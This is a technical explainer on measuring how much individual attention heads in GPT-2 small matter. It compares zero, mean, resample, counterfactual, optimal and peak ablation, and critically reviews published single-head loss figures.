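# How much each attention head in GPT-2 small matters: ablation and pruning measurements

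## GPT-2 small's attention heads and the loss they are measured by

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI described in 2019. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and its 144 attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. To find out what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Pruning removes heads permanently, usually many at once.

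The model's weights are public and have not changed since 2019, so a measurement from 2022 still describes the current model. Two published figures for the same head can disagree because the experiments differ in what they remove, what text they use or what they count as damage.

### Size and layout

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2 small and lists it with 12 layers, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of at most 1,024 tokens. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation gives 12 attention heads per layer. The original paper reported 117 million parameters, and some texts still call the model "117M". OpenAI later said that count was an error and corrected it to 124 million, and Hugging Face's page for the model also gives 124 million.

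The width is the length of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each position in the text. The stream starts as the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to the stream, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, adds its own. Before each of these steps, layer normalization rescales the copy of the stream used as input. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the same matrix that turned tokens into vectors. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

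### What one head computes

Both layers and heads count from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, and the full set runs from L0H0 to L11H11.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the fundamental action of a head as moving information between positions. A head has four weight matrices. At every position, three of them turn the 768-number input into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long (768 divided by 12). The rest of the computation, for a position i, goes as follows:

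1. The head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at i and at every earlier position, and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64. Later positions are out of reach.
2. A softmax turns these numbers into weights A(i,j) that sum to one. The full grid of weights is the attention pattern, and a head "attends to" the positions where its weights are large.
3. The head averages the values by these weights: r(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j), summing over j.
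4. The fourth matrix, the output matrix, expands r(i) from 64 numbers back to 768, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at i.

A head's queries and keys determine which positions it copies information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, but overwriting a head's output removes the effect of both.

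Most software does not compute the twelve outputs of a layer one by one. It stacks the twelve 64-number results into a single vector of 768 and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this comes to the same thing as running the heads separately. If the large matrix W is split into twelve blocks, one per head, then

W · [r₀, r₁, …, r₁₁] = W₀r₀ + W₁r₁ + … + W₁₁r₁₁

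and the layer's output is a plain sum with one term per head. This is why a head makes a convenient unit to remove. All twelve heads in a layer start from the same input, so deleting one term leaves the other eleven exactly as they were, and no other weight has to change.

Removing a head is a simple subtraction only at the point where its output would have been added. The MLP in the same layer, every later head and MLP, and the final normalization all receive an altered vector, and none responds to it strictly linearly. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLPs and set layer normalization aside for simplicity. Their result concerns the outputs of heads, and it does not imply that the increase in loss from removing two heads equals the sum of the increases from removing each alone.

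A head's size follows from its four matrices, each of 768 × 64 weights: 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608. That is about 0.16% of the model. The same arithmetic, applied to the whole network with an MLP hidden layer of 3,072 (four times the width), gives this breakdown:

| Component | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (shared by input and output) | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Position embedding | 786,432 | 0.6% |
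| 144 attention heads | 28,311,552 | 22.8% |
| 12 MLPs | 56,623,104 | 45.5% |
| Biases and layer normalization | 121,344 | 0.1% |
| Total | 124,439,808 | 100% |

Pruning half the heads therefore shrinks GPT-2 small by only about 11%. But parameter share is a poor guide to what heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) points out that attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information across positions. With all 144 heads removed, the model would keep 77% of its parameters but would have to predict each token from only the previous token and that token's position in the text.

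### Loss, perplexity and ΔL

GPT-2 small learned by predicting the next token, and the standard measure of how well it does so is the average cross-entropy loss. For a text of N predicted tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token | the tokens before it)

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats, and if it gives 1%, the loss is 4.6. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats per token.

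Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of N is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among N equally likely options. The damage from an ablation is ΔL, the loss with the head or heads removed minus the intact model's loss on the same text. Ablation multiplies perplexity by e^ΔL, so a ΔL of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, and a ΔL of 0.1 nats raises it by about 10.5%. A negative ΔL means that the model predicts that text better without the head or heads.

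*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured the intact model's loss on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public dataset that stands in for GPT-2's unreleased training text. Averaged over the first 1,024 positions of each document, the loss was 3.047 nats, a perplexity of 21.05. From that baseline, a ΔL of 0.01 raises perplexity to 21.26.

It is important that both losses come from the same text. Elsewhere in the same paper, a chart for L10H7 starts from an intact loss just above 3.03, apparently because it uses a different sample of OpenWebText. The two baselines differ by about 0.015 nats. When McDougall and colleagues replaced L10H7's direct contribution to the logits with its average, the loss in that chart rose by 0.0102 nats. Comparing an ablated model on one sample with an intact model on the other could completely hide an effect of that size, or make one appear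 where there is none.

The gaps between datasets are far larger. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.50 for the small model on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 75.20 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose sentences are in shuffled order. They calculated perplexity per dataset unit, which in both cases is the word, and a word often spans several GPT-2 tokens. A perplexity of 37.50 therefore corresponds to 3.62 nats per word, which is not directly comparable to 3.047 nats per token. Perplexity also depends on how the text is prepared. Undoing some of the datasets' formatting quirks, such as detached punctuation, lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

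### The kinds of head

Researchers have assigned functions to some of the 144 heads, and often refer to these heads by type when reporting ablation results. Many of the labels come from Wang and colleagues' study of one task, indirect object identification. In a typical example, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which breaks off at "John gave a drink to". It has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads of seven types.

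| Type | What it does | Heads in the account of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it forward | L2H2, L4H11 |
| Duplicate-token | Attends from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence and signals the repetition | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 |
| Induction | In a pattern A B … A, attends to B and raises its probability as the next token | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 |
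| Name-mover | Attends to an earlier name and raises its probability as the next token | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 |
| S-inhibition | Turns the name-movers' attention away from the repeated name, the subject (S) | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Negative | Lowers the probability of particular tokens, often ones already in the text | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Backup | Takes over the role of another head after the removal of that head | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 |

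Some heads fit their labels better than others. Wang and colleagues call L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9 "fuzzy" members of their types because their attention patterns are less distinct. The backup group is mixed because its members are just the eight heads outside the other groups with the largest direct effect after the name-movers are removed. Labels can also overlap. Wang and colleagues class L8H10 as an S-inhibition head, while McDougall and colleagues count it among the negative heads. A head's role can also vary with the text. In the sentences about Mary and John, the output of the induction heads mainly marks where the repeated name first occurred.

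### Three meanings of "how much a head matters"

A head's importance can mean how much the model's loss on ordinary text depends on it. ΔL on a broad sample such as OpenWebText measures this. Because ΔL is an average over all positions, it combines how often a head matters with how much. If removing a head raises the loss by 1 nat on one token in a hundred and doesn't change it elsewhere, ΔL is 0.01 nats, the same as if removing it raised the loss by 0.01 nats on every token.

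A head's importance can also mean how much one task depends on it. For indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's logit. The intact model averages 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, so the correct name is typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The score ignores the other 50,255 tokens, so a head that raised both names' logits equally could lower the loss without changing the logit difference.

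A head can reduce the task score and still improve the loss. In sentences about Mary and John, L10H7 works against the correct name, and the logit difference rises when Wang and colleagues replace the head's direct contribution with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names. McDougall and colleagues report that the same head lowers the loss on OpenWebText because it often suppresses repetitions that would have been wrong. Ranking heads by the naming task alone would make L10H7 look harmful.

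Whether a head can be removed along with others is a separate question, and it determines how far pruning can go. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the job. Removing one does no harm, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Removing two heads can also do less damage than the sum of their separate effects. If one head is useful only because a second head uses its output, removing the second after the first may add very little damage.

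The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small have the largest positive direct effect on the logit difference. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with their averages over sentences with unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The 5% drop is a fair measure of how well the model does the task without its name-movers, as long as the other 141 heads are in place. We can infer little from it about what the name-movers contribute in the intact model, and it doesn't show that the backup heads can be pruned safely too.

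## Zero, mean and resample ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed the name-movers, they replaced the heads' outputs with averages. Using zeros or the outputs from an unrelated sentence might have lowered the logit difference by more than 5%. These methods differ in what they substitute for a head's output. In each one, the researcher runs the model as usual up to the head, overwrites the head's output at each position, and runs the rest of the model on the altered residual stream.

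### What goes in place of the output

Let h(x) be the head's output on a text x, and let μ be the average of that output over some reference text. Any single output is then the sum of two parts:

h(x) = μ + [h(x) − μ]

The average is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the text. The bracketed term contains everything that depends on the input.

| Method | h(x) becomes | What disappears | What the loss then measures |
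|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The average and the input-dependent part | Performance when the head adds nothing at all |
| Mean | μ | The input-dependent part | Performance without the head's information, with its usual average still in place |
| Resample | h(x′), for a randomly chosen text x′ | The match between the output and the text | Performance when the head delivers a realistic output that belongs to the wrong text |

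Zero ablation requires only the model and a text to test it on. In GPT-2 small, it also removes a constant part of each head's output. Each head adds a learned bias to every value vector, and this bias passes through the weighted average unchanged because the attention weights sum to one. The bias therefore contributes the same vector to the residual stream at every position, whatever the head attends to.

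Mean ablation requires an extra pass over the reference text to compute the head's mean output, μ. If researchers use one μ for all positions, they can prune the head and get the same result as mean ablation by deleting its weights and adding μ to the attention layer's existing bias.

Resample ablation requires running the model a second time, on another input x′, to get the substitute output. The damage depends on which x′ is drawn, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

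*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls a method a total ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the text. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Adding random noise to the output does not, because some of the original output remains. Counterfactual ablation does not qualify either, because it takes the replacement from a deliberately matched text. For a sentence about Mary and John, the matched text is the same sentence with other names, so the head's output loses its information about the original names but keeps nearly everything else.

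Counterfactual ablation works well when a closely matching prompt exists, but ordinary text rarely has one. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later token by one position, so most of the swapped outputs end up at the wrong word.

### A toy case

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real head. Suppose that a head's output is a single number X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the damage from an ablation is the expected squared change in that number. Replacing X with a constant c costs

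E[(c − X)²] = (c − μ)² + σ²

Zero ablation sets c = 0, which gives an expected squared error of μ² + σ². Mean ablation sets c = μ, which gives σ². Resample ablation replaces X with an independent draw X′ from the same distribution. X′ has the same variance as X, so the expected squared error is E[(X′ − X)²] = 2σ². With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the errors are 10 for zero ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 2 for resample ablation.

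Under this measure, mean ablation never costs more than the other two. Whether zeroing or resampling costs more depends on whether μ is larger than σ. The choice can also reverse a ranking. Take a second head with μ = 0 and σ = 2:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with μ = 3, σ = 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Head with μ = 0, σ = 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Zeroing makes the first head look more important, and the other two methods favour the second, whose output varies more with the input.

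### Why the real loss can behave differently

Unlike ΔL, the squared change can't be negative. It also weights every direction in the residual stream equally. Later components respond strongly to some directions and not to others, so a head can have a large average output whose removal barely changes the loss.

According to Li and Janson, the mean is the best constant to insert when damage is measured as the squared distance between the intact and ablated models' outputs, and the model's output depends linearly on the head's. Neither condition holds for GPT-2 small when damage is measured as a loss in nats, and Li and Janson warn that in a highly nonlinear model the mean can be an arbitrarily poor choice. The mean may be a value that the head never produces. For example, if a head's output is always either +1 or −1, its mean is 0, which later components never receive from the intact head.

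One of the toy inequalities still holds for a head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logits without passing through later components. If we hold the final normalization fixed, this contribution enters the logits linearly. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss at an average of several logit vectors is never higher than the average of their losses. Mean ablation of the direct effect alone therefore gives an expected loss no higher than resampling from the same reference text. This is not guaranteed when the ablation also changes the outputs of later heads and MLPs.

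Resampling can also increase the loss by far more than twice as much as mean ablation does, because incorrect information can hurt predictions more than missing information. Li and Janson describe a classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, a sensible prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead supplies its value for the other input, the classifier assigns all the probability to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

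The loss is finite if the classifier instead puts 99% probability on whichever label the component indicates. Resampling gives it the right value half the time, for a loss of 0.01 nats, and the wrong value half the time, for a loss of 4.61 nats. The average is 2.31 nats, over three times the loss of the model that puts 50% on each label, although neither model has information about which input it received.

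### Does zeroing exaggerate importance?

Li and Janson use this distinction to divide ablation damage into two kinds. Deletion is the harm from losing information that the head carried about the text. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value's effect on later components. These components may process the text as if it were a different text, as in the classifier example, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce incoherent output.

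The standard objection to zero ablation is that it pushes the model into unfamiliar states, which raises the loss for reasons that have little to do with what the head was contributing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes one way this could happen in a model with MLPs. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum w · s of its input s, adds a bias b and applies a nonlinear function. If we ignore normalization, deleting a head with average output μ lowers that sum by w · μ on average, which has the same effect as changing the neuron's bias. A neuron that used to respond to a few tokens might now respond to most of them, or to none. The paper points out that an ablation can break neurons this way even if the head had no meaningful role.

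This is the best argument for mean ablation, which leaves the average input to each neuron unchanged, if we again ignore normalization. The advantage of resampling is that each substitute is an output the head really produces, so it has a normal size and direction, unlike a mean, which may never occur. The drawback is that the substitute carries specific information about the wrong text.

However, unfamiliarity alone is a weak objection to zero ablation. Li and Janson observe that a network's internal values nearly determine one another, so changing any one of them almost always creates a combination the model has never seen. This is also true of mean and resample ablation. A zero does no extra harm if later components treat it as they would the head's real output, and a familiar output can still cause errors in those components.

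The objection also depends on how ΔL is used. Deleting a head's weights and changing nothing else produces exactly the zero-ablated model, including the shifted neurons, so ΔL correctly predicts the pruned model's change in loss. Zeroing is also easy to reproduce because it uses no reference text or random draws. The objection applies when ΔL is used to measure the value of the information that the head supplied.

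An inflated ΔL can make an explanation of a head look better than it is. Olsson and colleagues published a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who tested explanations of heads in two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced an induction head's attention scores with a simple rule and found that the rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by ablating the head. In a hypothetical case where ablation raised the loss by 0.10 nats, recovering 65% would leave the loss 0.035 nats above the intact model's. If a harsher ablation had raised the loss by 0.20 nats, the same rule would have recovered 82.5%.

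### Optimal ablation

If a harmful replacement value is the problem, one solution is to search for the least harmful one. Li and Janson call this optimal ablation. It replaces the head's output with the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ D( M(x) ‖ M(x; h → a) ) ]

M(x) is the intact model's probability distribution for the next token, and M(x; h → a) is the distribution after overwriting head h's output with a. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first and equals zero when they are identical.

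No total ablation can do less expected damage than optimal ablation. Let g(a) be the expected damage from inserting the constant a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes it. A total ablation inserts a value that is independent of the text, so its expected damage is an average of g(a) over the values it might insert, and that average cannot be lower than the minimum, g(a*). In the toy case, g is lowest at the mean, so optimal and mean ablation are the same. A real network has no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

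The methods were compared in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, one at a time, and measuring the damage to the prediction at the end of each prompt.

| Method | Mean damage (KL) | Optimal damage as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
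| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Counterfactual mean ablation inserts the head's average over the matched sentences with other names, much as Wang and colleagues did for the name-movers.

For the median component, the best constant does about a ninth as much damage as zeroing. Zero and the best constant contain equally little information about the sentence, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. The same reasoning applies to mean ablation, which does three times as much damage to the median component as the best constant. This evidence supports the objection to zeroing, but it also counts against the usual alternatives.

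The first four methods differ less than the toy numbers might suggest. On average, zeroing does 44% more damage than mean ablation. It stands out more in how it ranks components, since its rankings agree with those of counterfactual ablation much less than any other method's do. Li and Janson treat optimal ablation's agreement with counterfactual ablation as a point in its favour, because matched sentences should cause little spoofing, though agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right.

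Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain under optimal ablation, because there may be no value that later components treat as neutral. They add that the method may draw out mechanisms the intact model did not use for the task, at least when it ablates much of the model. The constant is also trained on prompts of a single kind, so it could plausibly bias the model toward whatever those prompts have in common, such as ending with a name.

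These figures also can't be used in place of ΔL. They pool heads with MLPs, cover one kind of sentence, and compare the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's instead of with the actual next token. KL divergence is never negative, so a head whose removal improved the predictions would still be counted as damage. Li and Janson prefer KL divergence partly because it is efficient, since the intact model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, not just the one that actually comes next. They acknowledge that the two measures may give very different results.

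The choice of method matters even more when most of the model is ablated. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections between components and searched for small circuits, which are sets of connections that can do a task while everything else is ablated. On the indirect-object task, with 1,000 connections intact, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less damage than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resample ablation.

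The ablation method also affected how the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand compared with alternatives. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did 29% less damage than theirs. Under the other methods, automated search found circuits that had fewer connections and did 84–85% less damage. Those results alone might lead a reader to conclude that the handmade circuit explained the task poorly.

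### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing activations with their most common value instead of their average. They ablated units smaller than a head, which they call attention neurons. These are the individual numbers in a head's weighted average of values, before the output matrix expands it. GPT-2 small would have 64 per head. To find a neuron's most common value, they sorted its values over a dataset into narrow bins and took the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that a neuron has a resting value when the text contains nothing relevant, and that a replacement far from this value adds noise.

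They did not test GPT-2. Their models were OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, which predict the next token as GPT-2 does, RoBERTa Large, which fills in masked words, and a vision transformer. They chose neurons at random across the whole model, in steps of 10%, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They evaluated the language models on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. The intact Mistral had a loss of 1.89 nats per token, and ablation raised it to the following values:

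| Replacement | 50% of neurons ablated | 90% of neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 2.35 | 6.45 |
| Mean | 2.43 | 6.87 |
| Zero | 2.49 | 6.75 |
| Resample from random characters | 4.52 | 12.71 |
| Resample from random tokens | 4.71 | 7.25 |
| Resample from generated text | 5.88 | 10.80 |

Peak ablation did best, but with 50% of neurons ablated its lead over mean ablation was only 0.08 nats, about as large as the stated uncertainty of each figure. The order was the same in OPT at 50%, with losses of 2.93 for peak, 3.09 for mean and 3.19 for zero ablation. In the vision transformer, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. In RoBERTa with 90% of neurons ablated, resampling from random tokens did better than all three methods.

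Zero and mean ablation give similar results here because the mean is usually near zero. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention neurons have values spread roughly symmetrically around zero. By the toy formula, resampling should then raise the loss twice as much as mean ablation. On Mistral at 50%, resampling from random characters raised it by 2.63 nats, almost five times the 0.54 from mean ablation. The difference from the predicted factor of two is probably due in part to the random characters, which are much stranger than text from another document, the usual source of x′ in resample ablation.

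The experiment provides little evidence about single heads. Ablating a random half of the neurons leaves nearly every head partly working, whereas head ablation completely disables one head and leaves the others intact.

### Positions and reference text

Two researchers can both report a mean ablation and still have done different things. One may use a single average for the whole text:

μ = average of h(x, i) over all texts x and positions i

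Another may use a separate average for each position:

μ(i) = average of h(x, i) over all texts x

Replacing a head's output with a single average over all positions removes more than using a separate average for each position. In the toy case, the squared error from a single average is the average variance within each position plus the variance of μ(i) between positions. Separate averages avoid the second term because they preserve the head's average output at each position, such as the first or the 500th token. Which version is fairer depends on whether position counts as part of the head's information. The model already has the position embedding, but a head might pass that information on in a form that later components rely on.

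Li and Janson leave each head's output at the first position intact under every method. They put the same padding token there in every prompt, so a given head's output at that position is always the same and carries no information about the text. Heads may attend to this position when no other token gives them a strong signal, and overwriting it could disturb that. When Li and Janson use one constant for all positions, they start from an average that excludes the first ten positions, because early positions can behave oddly.

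Short prompts of unequal length also complicate mean and resample ablation. If one prompt is longer than all the rest, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own output, so mean ablation there removes nothing. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. For resampling, they truncate a longer substitute to the original prompt's length and pad a shorter one on the left.

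The text used to compute the mean can matter more than any of this. Suppose a head only signals that a name is coming next. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, its output would always be the same, so replacing it with its average over those prompts would show no damage. Zeroing the output would remove the signal, and so would replacing it with an average over OpenWebText, where names come next only occasionally. Mean ablation over task prompts therefore tests only the parts of a head's output that differ between the prompts.

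The damage from resampling likewise depends on how similar the prompts are to each other. Li and Janson also tested a task in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. These prompts all share one template, so a random substitute comes from a nearly identical sentence, and resampling does relatively little damage. The indirect-object prompts follow several templates, so a substitute may come from a sentence with different words at almost every position, and the damage is relatively high.

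### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Overwriting a head can change both where later heads attend and what they copy. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, which allows both, from a pattern-preserving ablation, which allows only the second. They use zeros in either case, though the same distinction would apply to averages or resampled outputs. The pattern-preserving version takes two runs:

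1. Run the intact model, save the attention pattern of every head, and discard the predictions.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

In a model without MLPs, every head is a linear operation once the attention patterns are fixed. Ablating a head then subtracts from the logits exactly the terms that pass through it, apart from a rescaling by layer normalization. This does not hold for GPT-2 small, because its MLPs are nonlinear.

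A pattern-preserving ablation keeps later heads' attention patterns fixed, so it can miss a head's main contribution. An induction head finds the right position partly because an earlier previous-token head has marked each position with the token before it. The induction head uses this information in its keys, so a pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head leaves the induction head attending to the right place. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another route in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head uses this in its queries to attend one token further along. A pattern-preserving ablation would miss that contribution too. For heads like these, the full ablation better reflects what the model loses.

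Olsson and colleagues published only pattern-preserving head ablations. They tested Anthropic's own models of one to six layers, evaluating each on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. These results are no substitute for measurements of GPT-2 small.

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, describe both versions and report similar results from them. They measured how well a model's predictions match human reading times, using three Pythia models and small GPT-2-style models of one and two layers that they trained themselves. The two methods are equivalent in the one-layer models, which have no later heads whose patterns could change, and in the two-layer models they can differ only for heads in the first layer. In GPT-2 small, 132 of the 144 heads have other heads in later layers, so there is much more room for the two methods to give different results.

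## Removing one head at a time on ordinary text

The simplest ablation experiment removes one head, measures the loss on a sample of text, restores the head and moves on to the next. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this would give a complete list of single-head loss increases, but nobody appears to have published such a list with the heads named. The table below covers four heads, from three studies with other aims. Ryu (2023), in *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 responds to plausible and implausible sentences. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads that detect whether a token has appeared before. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the model's weights to work out which components can read each other's output. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the indirect-object study.)

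| Head | Ablation | Text | Sample size | ΔL (nats) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H10 | Zero | One story by Hans Christian Andersen | 41 sentences | +1.25 | Ryu |
| L0H1 | Mean | Constructed sentences, one word repeated | 100 sentences | +0.037 | Balogh |
| L0H1 | Mean | Constructed sentences, no repeated word | 100 sentences | +0.054 | Balogh |
| L3H0 | Mean | Constructed sentences, one word repeated | 100 sentences | −0.002 | Balogh |
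| L3H0 | Mean | Constructed sentences, no repeated word | 100 sentences | −0.005 | Balogh |
| L4H11 | Mean | The Pile | 32 sequences of 256 tokens | +0.03 | Wang |

Only the last figure in the table was originally in nats. The first was converted from bits, at 0.693 nats per bit. Balogh gives percentage changes in perplexity, and a change of p percent equals a ΔL of ln(1 + p/100). The earlier figure of 0.0102 nats for L10H7 is not in the table because it covers only that head's direct contribution to the logits.

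Removing a single head can raise the loss by more than a nat or have no measurable effect. The heads can't be ranked from these measurements because the methods and texts differ. L0H10's figure is about 40 times L4H11's, but one comes from zeroing a head on a children's story and the other from mean ablation on the Pile. The constructed sentences are only loosely ordinary text, since they are short and follow a pattern, like "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". The four heads also can't represent the other 140, because researchers tend to report a head that stood out or that belongs to a type they were studying.

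Ryu removed all 144 heads one at a time, but published the results as a histogram without head labels. According to a footnote, the change was less than 0.1 bit (0.07 nats) for 95% of heads, or about 137. That leaves about seven with larger changes, of which Ryu identifies only L0H10.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) charts a pairwise Shapley importance score for every head by name. The score combines a head's own contribution with its interactions with other heads, and does not measure how much the loss increases when the head is removed. L0H1 has the lowest score in layer 0 and is the paper's standard example of a head to prune, but removing it raised perplexity by 4% to 6% in Balogh's experiment.

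### The L0H10 result

Ryu began with sentences from an earlier experiment on human reading times, such as ones about a plate or a letter that a butler "shattered". Ryu measured the verb's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. In the intact model, an implausible noun such as "letter" raised the verb's surprisal by an estimated 4.81 bits.

Ryu then looked for heads that might be responsible. A head qualified if the verb attended more to the plausible noun than to the implausible one in over 70% of comparisons. This had to hold both for the noun the verb applies to and for an unrelated noun elsewhere in the sentence. Ryu counts 18 such heads, although the printed list has 19 entries. Zeroing the whole set reduced the plausibility effect to 0.77 bits, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

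When the heads were instead removed cumulatively, most of the drop came when L0H10 was removed. Zeroing L0H10 alone cut the effect from 4.81 to 1.29 bits, even though its attention was not especially good at picking out the plausible noun. Zeroing it also made the verbs harder to predict in every type of sentence, by 2.79 bits on average. Zeroing 18 random heads added only 1.89 bits, averaged over 100 sets. Some of that increase may be due to L0H10, which would be in about one in eight of those sets.

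This suggested that L0H10 mattered for prediction in general. To test that, Ryu measured the model on Andersen's "The Money Box", first intact and then with each of the 144 heads removed one at a time. The intact model scored 5.47. Without L0H10 it scored 7.27, far higher than without most other heads.

The paper calls these scores perplexities, but they are average surprisals in bits. The formula that defines them averages log₂ probabilities without raising 2 to the result, and the footnote on the other heads gives their changes in bits. If the baseline of 5.47 were an ordinary perplexity, the loss would be 1.70 nats per token, but the same model's loss on OpenWebText is 3.047. In bits, 5.47 equals 3.79 nats, or an ordinary perplexity of 44, which is far more believable for a nineteenth-century story.

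Removing L0H10 therefore added 1.80 bits (1.25 nats) and raised the ordinary perplexity from about 44 to about 154. Treating the scores as perplexities would give an increase of ln(7.27/5.47) = 0.28 nats, less than a quarter of the real increase.

The experiment used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The paper's list of heads includes both a layer 0 and a head 0, so its numbering matches the one used here. The experiment removed heads by "replacing attention values with zeros", following Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable, set to 1 to keep the head and 0 to remove it, and tested this on a translation model and on BERT, a model that fills in masked words. "Attention values" could mean the attention weights or the value vectors, but setting either to zero makes the head's weighted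 sum zero, so both are zero ablations.

The main weakness is that the text is only 41 sentences by one author, a poor sample of English. The paper doesn't state whether the model processed them separately or as one continuous text, and it describes the average as taken over tokens in one place and over words in another. The increase is too large to be an accident of sampling, especially as the plausibility sentences show an even larger one. But the second decimal place of 1.25 means little, and the figure for web text could be quite different.

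### What a sample of 8,192 tokens can resolve

Wang removed L4H11, one of the previous-token heads, as one step in a study of larger groups of heads, replacing its output with a single average over all prompts and positions. Loss on the Pile rose by 0.03 nats, a 3% rise in perplexity. The loss figure is rounded, so the increase could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035 nats, before accounting for sampling error.

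The sample has 32 × 256 = 8,192 tokens. Whether that is enough depends on whether the intact and ablated models are run on the same text. Suppose the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats and each model were run on a different sample of this size. The difference between their average losses would then have a standard error of 3 × √(2/8,192) = 0.047 nats, which is larger than the effect. Running both models on the same text avoids most of this noise, because a token that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The standard error then depends on how much the difference between the two losses varies from token to token.

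Neighbouring tokens share a topic and style, so 8,192 tokens provide less evidence than 8,192 independent measurements would. A cautious approach is to compute ΔL for each of the 32 sequences and treat those values as the independent observations. If their standard deviation is s, the standard error of the mean is s/√32, and the 95% confidence interval is the mean ± about 2.04 standard errors. A mean of 0.03 nats is then distinguishable from zero if s is below about 0.083 nats, and from 0.01 nats if s is below about 0.055 nats.

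Wang gives neither s nor an error bar for the 0.03 figure. The paper reports that its results are stable across random seeds, changing by at most 1.1 points. However, points are the unit of its copying scores, and the Pile sample was the same throughout, so this is weak evidence that the 0.03 is reliable. The figure is reasonable evidence of a small positive effect, but it is not precise enough to rank L4H11 above a head measured at 0.02 on a similar sample.

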